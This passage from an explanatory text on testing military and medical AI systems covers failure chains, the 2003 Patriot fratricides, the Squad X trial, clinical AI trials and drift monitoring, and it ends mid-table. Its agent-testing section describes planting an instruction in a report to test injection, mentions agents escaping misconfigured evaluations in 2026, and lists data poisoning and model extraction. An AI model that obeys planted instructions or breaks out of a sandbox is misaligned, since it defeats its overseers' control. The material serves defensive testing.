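A chain of good parts can still lose a noticeable share of the pictures. Suppose that the invented detector depends on four links (camera, data link, computer and display) and each delivers 98% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all four deliver is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁴, or about 92.2%

The analyst and detector find 85.5% of vehicles when every picture arrives, so recall is now

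85.5% × 0.922, or about 79%

Nobody has changed the model or the analyst. With ten links that each deliver 98% of the time, the chain would deliver only about 82% of the time. For a four-link chain to deliver 99% of the time, each link would have to deliver about 99.75% of the time.

Multiplying the rates is valid only if a failure in one link does not make failures in the others more or less likely. Hot weather can break this assumption by affecting every link at once. Suppose that it cuts each link's success rate to 90% on one day in five, and that no link fails on the other days. Each link still averages 98%, but on hot days the whole chain delivers only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and recall falls to about 56%. Averaged over all days, the chain delivers about 93% of the time, slightly more often than if the links failed independently. Reporting only the average would hide the days when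 the system misses almost half the vehicles.

Shared causes can also make a backup nearly useless. If two radio links each fail 2% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down together 0.04% of the time. If they share a power supply and every failure comes from that supply, both are down together 2% of the time, 50 times as often.

The lost pictures may also be the ones that matter most. If the radio fails mainly in narrow valleys and the enemy parks its vehicles there, losing 2% of the pictures could mean missing 20% of the vehicles. Testers can look for shared causes of failure by fault injection, deliberately breaking one thing, such as a power supply or an antenna, and recording everything that fails with it.

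### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. Patriot used programmed criteria rather than a learned model, but official reviews show how weaknesses in several parts of a system can combine.

On 22 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado as it returned to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Its classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, Patriot would probably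 have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Automatic identification should have prevented the launch. An aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment replies to a coded radio signal. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted code, was working but received no reply from the Tornado. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had checked the IFF before engine start and found it working.

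Coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor. If the power failure disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, though, Mode 1 would not have worked either.

Missing communications equipment was probably another shared cause. The battery's own set was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of surrounding aircraft, which might have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly even without IFF. The inquiry thought the lack of direct links might also have made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes.

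On 2 April two Patriots brought down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and found three wider problems. Mode 4 identification performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems did not share enough data, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operation was also largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack, but this war involved nine engagements of enemy missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened crews' ability to keep track of aircraft.

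A test of missile defence alone would not have revealed any of this. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

The board estimated that Patriot units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. In a million observations, a two-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake would produce two on average. To show from failure-free trials alone that the rate was lower, testers would need about 1.5 million independent ones. Creating the dangerous combinations deliberately is more practical. Testers could disable the missiles and fly a friendly aircraft towards a battery with its IFF switched off, the Mode 1 codes missing and the data link down. The system would pass if it never recommended firing during the planned runs.

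The British reviewers recommended checking each aircraft's IFF with a control station after take-off, and fitting a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The check after take-off tests the aircraft and the ground equipment together, whereas the check before the Tornado's flight had tested only the aircraft. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's major actions, which would require new software, displays and training.

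### A collision between autonomous boats

In July 2025 an autonomous boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second autonomous boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, went over its deck and crashed back into the water, according to Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. Weeks earlier, in a separate Navy test, an incident with another BlackSea boat threw the captain of a support boat into the water, according to Dawn's version of the report.

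TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025), a summary of the Reuters report, mentions software problems, communication failures and human error, and points to a need for better coordination between onboard systems and external software. These explanations come from press reporting based on about a dozen people familiar with the programme, so they are less certain than the findings of the Tornado inquiry.

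This collision happened because one boat stopped and another failed to avoid it, so testing each boat alone in open water would not have covered it. A simple integration test would place a stationary boat in the path of a moving one. Testers should repeat the run with the stationary boat's radio off, since a software failure that stops a boat might also stop it from reporting its position. The requirement for passing could be that the moving boat stays at least 50 metres away in every run.

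### Agents, tools and permissions

An AI agent built on a language model can act through software tools, for example by searching files or sending messages. The Pentagon's February 2025 guidebook leaves the problems specific to testing generative AI to later editions, but the five activities still apply. Suppose the invented vehicle-detection system now includes an agent that reads confirmed reports, looks up earlier sightings and drafts messages to headquarters. The parts to test then include the agent's tools, permissions and memory, and any other agents it works with.

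Tools can fail in misleading ways. If the map search times out and returns an empty list, the agent may report that an area contains no vehicles. Testers can force this failure and check that the agent reports that the search failed.

Permissions need a test that does not depend on the agent's choices. Suppose the agent may draft messages but only the analyst may send them. If the agent never tries to send one, testers don't learn whether the system would stop it. They can use a short program to send forbidden requests directly to the messaging tool with the agent's access rights. The permission system passes only if it refuses and records every request. Testers can then hide an instruction to send a message in a report that the agent will read, and see whether the agent obeys. If it does, the permission system must still block the message.

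An agent's memory can carry a mistake from one task to the next. Testers might insert a false sighting on Monday, correct it on Tuesday and check on Wednesday that the agent no longer uses it. They should clear the memory between runs that are supposed to be independent, or an answer from the first may help the agent in the second.

Several agents can also make one error look like agreement. One agent mistakenly reports a vehicle, two others repeat the report, and the first treats their messages as confirmation. Headquarters then sees three reports that all come from the same mistake. Pomales and colleagues recommend testing each AI component both alone and with the rest of the system. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends looking for unplanned interactions through free-play tests, in which participants do not follow a script.

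In a long task, the success rates of the steps multiply, as they do in a long chain of equipment. If a task takes 20 independent steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes the whole task without an error only about 67% of the time. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better, but an early mistake that spoils later steps can make the final result much worse than you would expect from the number of errors.

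### Faults in the test environment

An agent can act on the computers that run the test as well as on the task, so testers need to check the test environment too. In 2026, misconfigured evaluations let AI agents reach computer systems outside the tests. Before each run, testers can use an ordinary program to attempt outside connections, open forbidden files and use passwords that the agent should not have. The environment passes if it blocks and records every attempt. Testers should repeat the check after any change to the network or the tools, and keep a stop control that the agent cannot alter.

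Even a well-isolated environment can give false results. Suppose the scoring program counts missed vehicles only in pictures for which it receives a reply. A detector that crashes on every difficult picture would then get an excellent score. Testers can find such faults by first running a control that always gives the correct answer, which should get full marks, and one that never answers, which should fail. If either control gets the wrong score, the test is not ready to use.

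Simulated parts can also perform better than the real ones. According to the guidebook, a simulation that officials have approved for testing conventional systems will probably need new approval for testing AI. Testers can replay a real flight in the simulator and compare the results. If the real radio link delivered 92% of the pictures over hilly ground and the simulated one delivers 99%, they should correct the simulator before using it to predict other flights. Agreement on one flight is limited evidence, because a simulator that matches the real link over low hills may still be inaccurate for a deep valley.

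## Testing the whole system with real users in realistic conditions

After integration testing, the hypothetical vehicle detector works with its drone, radio link and display, and the earlier tests suggest that an analyst using it will find about 79% of vehicles. In an operational test, an ordinary analyst searches real terrain for vehicles that someone has tried to hide. The test may confirm the 79% figure, and it may also expose problems that nobody thought of in the laboratory.

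### What has to be realistic

Five parts of the test should resemble actual use: the system, its users, their task, the environment and the opponent. Each has a substitute that is easier to arrange but tends to make the system look better than it is. The entries below are for the invented detector.

| Part | Cheaper version | Realistic version |
|---|---|---|
| System | The developers' own drone and a fast computer | The drone, computer and manuals that units will receive |
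| Users | Analysts who helped design the screen | Analysts from an ordinary unit, with the planned training |
| Task | An hour of searching with nothing else to do | A full shift, with radio calls to answer and reports to write |
| Environment | Clear weather over a familiar test range | Haze, hills and a radio link shared with other units |
| Opponent | Lorries parked where the test plan puts them | A crew that wants to stay hidden and chooses how |

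The Department of Defense manual on operational testing applies the same idea to data. The test set that only outside testers hold should include faulty inputs and examples unlike the training data, and it should grow over time.

Under the manual, testers also examine whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was designed for, and whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour. For the detector, testers could send the drone over a snow-covered pass without warning the analyst. The detector's developers never claimed that it works on snow, so a good result would be that she notices the alarms have become unreliable and searches the pictures herself.

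The December 2024 version of the manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. Testers of a military chatbot therefore have less official guidance than testers of the detector, which makes civilian trials of language models particularly useful to them.

### Four qualities

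American military testers judge a system on up to four qualities. Effectiveness is how well typical users accomplish their mission with it. Suitability is whether a unit can keep it in service, which depends on things like reliability, maintenance, training and safety. Survivability is whether it can avoid or withstand an enemy's attempts to disable it. Lethality is its ability to damage a target, and applies only to weapons and the systems that direct them.

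A system can do well on one quality and badly on another. If the detector finds 80% of vehicles but needs an engineer from the manufacturer every morning, it is effective but unsuitable for a remote base. If a cheap radio jammer can stop it from working, it has a survivability problem.

AI adds new ways to attack a system. The manual requires survivability and lethality tests to include poisoned data, inputs designed to deceive the model, and attempts to query it or extract information from it. An enemy who captured a drone, for example, could run thousands of pictures through its model to find a paint pattern that the model fails to detect.

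The manual also tells testers to collect evidence on performance across the full range of operating conditions. A simple pass would be less useful, because a commander about to search open farmland may need a different answer from the same trial than one about to search a forest.

### Designing a trial

Suppose that a first field trial of the invented detector hides 20 vehicles and an analyst using the detector finds 16, or 80%. The simple confidence interval used for large samples is unreliable with so few cases. Wilson's interval works better:

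(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.8, n = 20 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92%. It includes both the predicted 79% and the 60% that analysts achieve without the detector in this example, so the trial can't show whether the detector helps.

To show that, testers need a comparison group without the detector and more vehicles. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two success rates at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

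n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a rise from 60% to 80% takes about 79 vehicles in each group. Detecting a rise to 70% takes about 350 in each, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

Testers then choose the factors to vary and a few settings, or levels, for each. The trial might use open ground or trees, midday or dusk, a clear or jammed radio link, and the detector on or off. These four factors make 16 combinations. Flying each combination twice makes 32 flights, and hiding five vehicles per flight makes 160 vehicles in total.

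Every flight contributes to the comparison for every factor. Sixteen flights have the detector on and 16 have it off, and the same 32 flights divide evenly between open ground and trees. If testers instead changed one factor at a time from a standard flight, they would have five kinds of flight and only about six flights of each. They would also never test combinations of changes, such as flying at dusk over trees with the link jammed.

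Testers should randomize the order of flights with and without the detector. If all the flights with the detector took place in a sunny first week, nobody could separate its effect from that of the weather. Testers can reduce this problem further by pairing a flight with the detector and one without it on the same day. The crews hiding the vehicles should not know whether the detector is on, because they might try harder when it is.

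Here is an invented set of results:

| Ground | With detector | Without detector | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 33 of 40 (82.5%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 20 points (1 to 39) |
| Trees | 23 of 40 (57.5%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 2.5 points (−19 to 24) |
| Both | 56 of 80 (70%) | 47 of 80 (59%) | 11 points (−3 to 26) |

If the contract required 70%, the system would pass narrowly, even though the trial provides almost no evidence that it helps a commander in the forest. The interval there is wide, so the detector could still be useful under trees. The 17.5-point gap between the two benefits could also be due to chance. The report should say that the detector probably helps on open ground and that its value under trees is unknown. If performance in the forest matters, the next test flights should take place there.

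These intervals treat the vehicles as independent. Five vehicles on one flight share the same weather and analyst, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater.

Testers also need to decide beforehand when they will stop. They can end a trial at any moment under safety rules, for instance if the drone leaves the test range. Stopping because the results look good raises the risk of a false positive. If the detector made no difference and testers checked for a significant result after each of five equal batches, they would find one about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a single check at the end. To allow early stopping, they can require stronger evidence at each check. With five checks, a significance level of about 1.6% each time keeps the overall risk near 5%.

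In 2021 American military testers proposed smaller, more frequent operational tests in place of one large event at the end. If the system found 16 of 20 vehicles in each of five trials, each trial would have the same wide interval, but the combined result of 80 out of 100 would have a narrower one, about 71% to 87%. Users would also find a confusing screen as early as the first trial. But developers will probably change the system between trials, so the total would combine results from several versions. Repeating a few identical flights in every trial would help testers see whether a change mattered.

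### Errors too rare to count

Some errors are serious enough that even one would be a disaster. Suppose the analyst and the detector must never report an ambulance as an armoured vehicle. If they handle 300 ambulances in trials without making this mistake, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate. A unit that sees 1,000 ambulances a year could still make ten such mistakes. Reducing the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 ambulances, which no field trial will provide.

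Testers can get a tighter upper limit on the system's error rate by estimating the detector's and the analysts' errors separately. Suppose the detector labelled 12 of the 300 ambulances as armoured vehicles, or 4%, and the analysts corrected all 12. This is weak evidence that analysts catch nearly all such errors, because analysts who miss 22% of them would still have a 5% chance of correcting 12 in a row. Multiplying 4% by 22% gives a limit of 0.9%, hardly better than before. But testers can show the analysts 300 recorded pictures of wrongly labelled ambulances, mixed with ordinary work. If the analysts correct every one, the upper limit on their miss rate falls to about 1%. Combined with the detector's 4% error rate, this suggests a limit of about 0.04% for the whole system, or 0.07% if the detector's true error rate is near the top of its interval.

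This argument depends on the recorded pictures being as hard to interpret as those in the field, and on analysts being as careful with them. Testers can strengthen it by staging the worst cases, such as an ambulance parked under a net beside real armoured vehicles. They can also add a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, such as software that blocks target reports near known hospitals, and test it separately. None of this proves the error will never happen, but it is much better evidence than a clean record alone.

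### Eight Marines and a sensor

A DARPA programme called Squad X tested an AI system against Marines who were free to adapt. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts the trial from a book by the defence researcher Paul Scharre, who heard about it from Phil Root of DARPA. The system was supposed to detect people approaching a squad. For six days, the Marines walked around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh, the organisers challenged them to reach the robot and touch it without being detected.

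All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling as they went, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. None of them looked like the walking people the system had learned to recognise.

An ordinary algorithm test could easily have missed this weakness. Test pictures held back from the first six days would also have shown Marines walking around, so a good score on them would not have revealed the problem. The trial exposed it in a day because people had a clear goal and could choose how to reach it.

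The trial is much weaker as a measurement. If the eight attempts were independent, zero detections would give an upper limit of about 31% on the detection rate for attempts of this kind. They weren't fully independent, because some Marines worked in pairs and all of them could share ideas. The account also doesn't include a comparison with a human sentry or the system's detection rate for people who simply walked up to it.

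According to DARPA's *Squad X*, the programme's purpose was to develop and validate prototypes, so this experiment tested unfinished equipment. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not represent what AI could do in 2023. The experiment is good evidence that a detector trained on a narrow set of behaviour can fail completely against people who try something else, but not that every later detector would fail.

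A follow-up trial could record how much each trick hampers the attacker. Somersaulting for 300 metres is slow and exhausting, and makes it hard to carry a weapon. A sensor that forces attackers to approach this way might still be useful. Developers could also add somersaults and boxes to the training data, but the Marines would then need to try again, preferably with new tricks.

### An eye-screening system in Thailand

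Medical trials provide numbers that are mostly missing from the public military record. An early warning came from Thailand, where Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed staff at eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes, and a Google model checked the photos for damage caused by diabetes.

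The model had matched specialists in earlier tests on good photographs. In the clinics, many nurses worked in rooms that were too bright, and the system rejected about a fifth of their pictures as too poor to grade. Slow internet connections also delayed results. Patients whose pictures were rejected might have to travel to see a specialist elsewhere.

A system's accuracy on the pictures it accepts does not account for patients whose pictures it rejects. Suppose a model detects 90% of disease in the pictures it accepts and rejects 21% of all pictures, with disease equally common in both groups. It then detects only 0.90 × 0.79, or about 71%, of all cases. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether patients' eyesight improved, so it is useful mainly for the faults it found.

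### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial, which tested AI in Swedish breast screening, was large enough to measure an outcome that takes years to appear. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram, or breast X-ray. In MASAI, according to Lund University, AI gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

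Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to ordinary double reading. They then counted interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

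There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand that AI would count as "non-inferior", meaning not unacceptably worse, if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met that criterion. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The lead author, Jessie Gommers, told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was not powered to show superiority, although the results suggested a possible benefit.

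Non-inferiority was worth showing because AI reduced radiologists' workload. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier results from the same trial, in which reading workload fell by 44% and screening detected 29% more cancers.

Sensitivity, the medical term for recall, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The missed cancers are the interval cancers, so a rise in sensitivity can mean that screening detected more cancers or that fewer interval cancers followed.

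The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. If the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. So roughly two-thirds of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening and one-third from fewer interval cancers. Finding more cancers is valuable if they would have become dangerous, but some grow too slowly ever to cause harm. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to where they began, which is reassuring, but longer follow-up would be better evidence that the extra detections were valuable.

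Testing the algorithm on old mammograms could not have settled any of this, because radiologists might read less carefully when the AI gives a low score, or spend the time they save on difficult cases. Only a trial of radiologists using the AI in actual screening could show how it affected the women's health, and the trial had to follow them long enough to count the cancers that nobody had seen at screening.

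### An assistant for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where most clinicians are clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship. Its AI Consult tool uses a language model, GPT-4o, to check their notes during a visit. It displays a green mark if it finds no problem and a yellow one for a moderate concern. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician still makes every decision.

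In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the introduction of an AI decision support tool in 15 Penda clinics from January to April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half the clinicians. The study compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who didn't. It covered 39,849 visits, although the paper's figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. Outside physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

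In the main period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. For treatment, the tool prevented an error in about one visit in 14. The two treatment figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. These rates are very high, and partly reflect the raters' standards. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance. The raters also saw only the written record, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make care look better than it was.

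The live trial exposed several faults that earlier tests had missed or could only partly reveal. Researchers watching clinicians at work found that responses had become very slow because so many people were using the tool at once. Engineers rebuilt the software to answer in under three seconds on average. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect medicine, too late for the tool's advice to be useful.

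Many clinicians also ignored the alerts. The researchers could measure this because the tool ran silently for the comparison group, recording the alerts it would have shown. At first, 35 to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. After the software improvements, and after Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues, the rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

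In the first month, before this coaching, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. The later 13% drop was the combined effect of the tool, the coaching and faster software, so a clinic that buys only the software should not expect the same result. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

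*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The researchers assigned clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who learns from the AI's advice on one patient may apply it to the next. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing more urgent care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

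Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI, but the groups were unevenly spread among the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, and another had 90 with and 585 without. After adjusting for clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial did not show a benefit, but a small one remains possible.

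The clinicians' decisions seemed to improve. Among 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, those with AI had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis and treatment plan. This finding is the headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). But there was no clear change in patients' outcomes over the following two weeks. Many patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, which makes such a change hard to detect.

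Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged 918 mostly or completely safe and appropriate, and 42 to some degree unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly in 573, and ignored it in 232. A test of the model alone would have measured the quality of the advice but not how often clinicians followed it.

The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the AI. With no serious harm linked to the AI among the 4,693 patients analysed in the AI group, the zero-failure limit is about 0.06%. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean the AI seriously harmed about 250 patients annually. The true number may well be zero, but the trial was too small to show it. An outside calculation suggested that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more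 than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial.

### From the trial to the field

A trial result applies most directly to places like those in the trial. If conditions elsewhere differ in known ways, testers can adjust the result, as they can when testing the algorithm alone. In the invented drone trial, half the vehicles were under trees. If 80% are under trees where the unit is going, expected recall with the detector falls from 70% to 62.5%, and the expected benefit over unaided analysts falls from about 11 percentage points to about 6. This calculation assumes that trees in the new region are much like those in the trial and that no other difference matters.

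The Department of Defense manual suggests measuring how closely the test data match the operational environment, including whether important combinations of features are present. A poor match is a clear warning, but a good match shows similarity only in the features that testers recorded.

The comparison group also affects how well a result applies elsewhere. Swedish radiologists using AI were compared with two radiologists reading each mammogram. In a country where only one radiologist reads each image, AI would have an easier standard to beat but less reading work to save. Penda already had regular audits and feedback, which Agweyu and colleagues think may have left less room for improvement than elsewhere. A poorer clinic might benefit more from good advice, but it might also have slow internet and nobody to coach the staff, so the benefit could just as easily be smaller.

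Finding out how the system produced its benefit in the trial can help evaluators judge these possibilities. If AI Consult helped because clinicians changed prescriptions after red alerts, a new clinic can check early whether its clinicians do the same. This check requires far fewer patients than another trial that measures treatment failure.

### Objections to field trials

Small field trials are better suited to finding faults than to measuring rates. Eight Marines were enough to expose a serious weakness, and watching clinicians at work was enough to discover that AI Consult was too slow. But in the drone trial, 32 flights were not enough to show whether the detector helps under trees. To measure a modest benefit or a rare harm, testers have to add evidence from larger and cheaper tests.

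Objections about cost and delay are harder to answer. Running AI Consult cost only four US cents per patient, but the Kenyan trial needed staff to telephone thousands of patients on days 3 and 14, and six family physicians to judge the results. MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021 and reported its main outcome in 2026. Few developers would leave a model unchanged for that long. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time, since newer models will probably reason better.

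Early results can reduce the delay. MASAI published its workload findings in 2023, years before the count of interval cancers was ready. Hospitals could use these findings to decide whether to keep testing the system, but not whether it was safe to rely on. Some results also remain useful after the model is replaced. A newer model with better advice will still be of little use if clinicians ignore that advice or receive it after the patient has left.

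People may also behave differently because they know someone is watching. An analyst in a trial may check every alarm carefully and become careless a month later. A comparison group helps if observation affects both groups equally. But being watched could make clinicians pay more attention to AI alerts, which clinicians without the tool don't receive. In the 2025 Penda study, managers tracked how each clinician responded and shared the scores, so observation helped make the tool work.

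Testers can reduce the problem by using records the system keeps anyway and running the trial long enough for the novelty to fade. They can also withhold some information from participants. In the Kenyan randomised trial, neither the patients nor the staff who telephoned them knew which clinicians had the AI. The clinicians had to know, because the alerts appeared on their screens.

The most difficult objection to trials of military systems is that they cannot reproduce an enemy. Soldiers who play the opponent are not risking their lives, and safety rules may prevent them from jamming radios or firing at a drone under test. They have a few days to find a weakness, whereas a real enemy may have months and a captured drone to study. Testers can make up for some of the missing time by giving the opposing team the model's documentation and a copy of the system to practise on. They can also reward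 the team for every successful trick.

The manual recommends combining live tests with simulation so that testers can explore dangerous conditions and failures safely. In a simulation, an opponent can jam every radio and shoot down every drone. But programmers can only include tactics they have thought of, and few would have thought of a tactic like somersaults. It is better to let people discover such tactics in the field first, then use the simulation to vary the speed, distance and lighting thousands of times.

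## Testing again after release and after each update

A field trial tests one version of a system over a few weeks or months. The hypothetical vehicle detector could pass its trial in July and find far fewer vehicles by November, even with unchanged software. CDAO's 2024 framework gives examples of what causes such drift: a dirty lens, autumn vegetation, changed clothing and a new sensor.

Each cause needs a different check. A dirty lens leaves a smudge in the same place in every picture, so a simple program can detect it within one flight without knowing where the vehicles are. Autumn is predictable, so testers can try the detector on last year's autumn pictures before the leaves turn. Engineers plan sensor changes, so they can fly the old and new cameras together over the same ground and compare the alarms.

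A change in clothing is the hardest to notice. A model that learned to find soldiers in summer uniform may miss them in winter coats, but a person fills so few pixels that the overall statistics of the pictures hardly change. New paint on lorries would cause the same problem for the vehicle detector. Testers would find the missed detections only by comparing the alarms with correct answers.

The users can change as well. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of a Pentagon toolkit for responsible AI, tells programmes to monitor for operators who lose their skills or misuse the system. An analyst who has relied on alarms for a year may be worse at finding vehicles without them. Her unit could measure this by having her search a few pictures each month with the detector switched off.

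### Detecting drift without correct answers

In service, correct answers may arrive weeks late, when a patrol reaches the place in the picture, or never. The number of alarms is available at once. If V of 100,000 tiles hold vehicles, the invented detector should raise about

0.95V + 0.01(100,000 − V)

alarms, which is 1,094 when V is 100. Suppose the number rises to 1,500. If the detector works as before, there must now be about 532 vehicles. If there are still 100, its false-alarm rate has probably risen from 1% to about 1.4%. An analyst can tell these cases apart by checking 100 randomly chosen alarms, because about 34 would be real in the first case and only about six in the second.

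Missed vehicles are much harder to count. The detector normally raises no alarm on 98,906 of the 100,000 tiles, and only five of those contain vehicles. An analyst who checked 1,000 randomly chosen tiles without alarms would have about a 5% chance of finding a missed vehicle.

Testers therefore need vehicles whose positions they already know, such as the unit's own lorries, which can report where they are. Suppose the drone passes over 100 of these a week, and the unit investigates whenever the detector finds fewer than 90. If recall is still 95% and the misses are independent, the detector will find fewer than 90 by chance in about 1% of weeks. If recall has fallen to 85%, the unit has about a 90% chance of noticing within a week. But nobody is trying to hide the unit's own lorries, so some should be parked under nets and trees.

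Late answers are still useful if testers file them under the date of the picture. A patrol that finds a lorry in November may provide evidence of how the detector performed in August. But patrols mostly visit places where the detector raised an alarm, so their reports are better evidence about false alarms than about missed vehicles.

### Releasing a system in steps

Monitoring finds a fault only after it has occurred in service, so it is sensible to begin with limited use. At first, the detector might only sort recorded pictures after a flight. Two selected units could then use it live, and other units could follow if those two have no serious trouble.

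The size of each expansion matters. If the first N flights produce no dangerous fault, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of about 3/N on the fault rate, so the next M flights could bring as many as 3M/N faults on average. After 100 clean flights, 1,000 more could bring 30 faults, while 200 more could bring six. If those 200 are also clean, the limit for the following 1,000 flights falls to ten faults. These are pessimistic limits rather than predictions, and they assume that new users fly in similar conditions.

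Some systems are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate convincingly. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) proposes releasing them in steps. It was written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The idea comes from the training of doctors. A new neurosurgery resident performs low-risk tasks while an experienced surgeon watches. The surgeon also asks what the resident would do in harder cases, and allows more independence if the answers are good.

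Porter and colleagues call their version "graded autonomy with limited capability fielding". Developers finish all of a system's functions, but testers at first approve only the least risky useful one. For example, they might approve an autonomous fighter only for reconnaissance. On those missions, it would also record when it would have made an electronic attack. If evaluators were satisfied with these decisions, they could approve electronic attacks, with a person authorising each one.

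The fighter has to make these records itself, because nobody can reconstruct its decisions afterwards. Porter and colleagues want nearly every autonomous system to have built-in infrastructure for recording data, including a secure route from the system to its developers and evaluators. An enemy who read the records might partly reverse engineer the system, and one who altered them might poison its later training.

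Recorded decisions are weaker evidence than real ones. If an aircraft only records that it would have attacked, nobody reacts, so evaluators can't see how it would have handled the reaction. Evaluators also need a reliable standard for judging the recorded decisions. If the invented detector recorded 400 reports that it would have sent without the analyst, and she confirmed 392 of them, some of the eight disagreements could be her mistakes.

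Another objection is ethical. Graded autonomy moves part of the test into service, so the first units and any civilians nearby face dangers that later users avoid. The comparison with doctors is weak here because a surgeon stands beside the resident and can take over, while a soldier supervising a fast aircraft by radio may have only a second or two to do so. A hospital can also ask its patients for consent.

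Porter and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that an operator can serve as a safety net only for tasks a person can meaningfully oversee. They also recommend separate safety software, such as a program the Air Force was developing to take control if an aircraft entered forbidden conditions.

Waiting also has risks if the system would protect soldiers, and a full release would expose many more people to the same unknown faults. Release in steps therefore still makes sense, but the objection does limit what the first step should include. A detector that sorts old pictures can fail without hurting anyone, while one that sends targets straight to artillery could kill people even if only one unit has it.

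### Updates that move the mistakes

Suppose developers retrain the vehicle detector, and testers run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 vehicles. Each version misses 50. Both miss the same 20 vehicles, but the new version also misses 30 that the old version found.

| Vehicles missed | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
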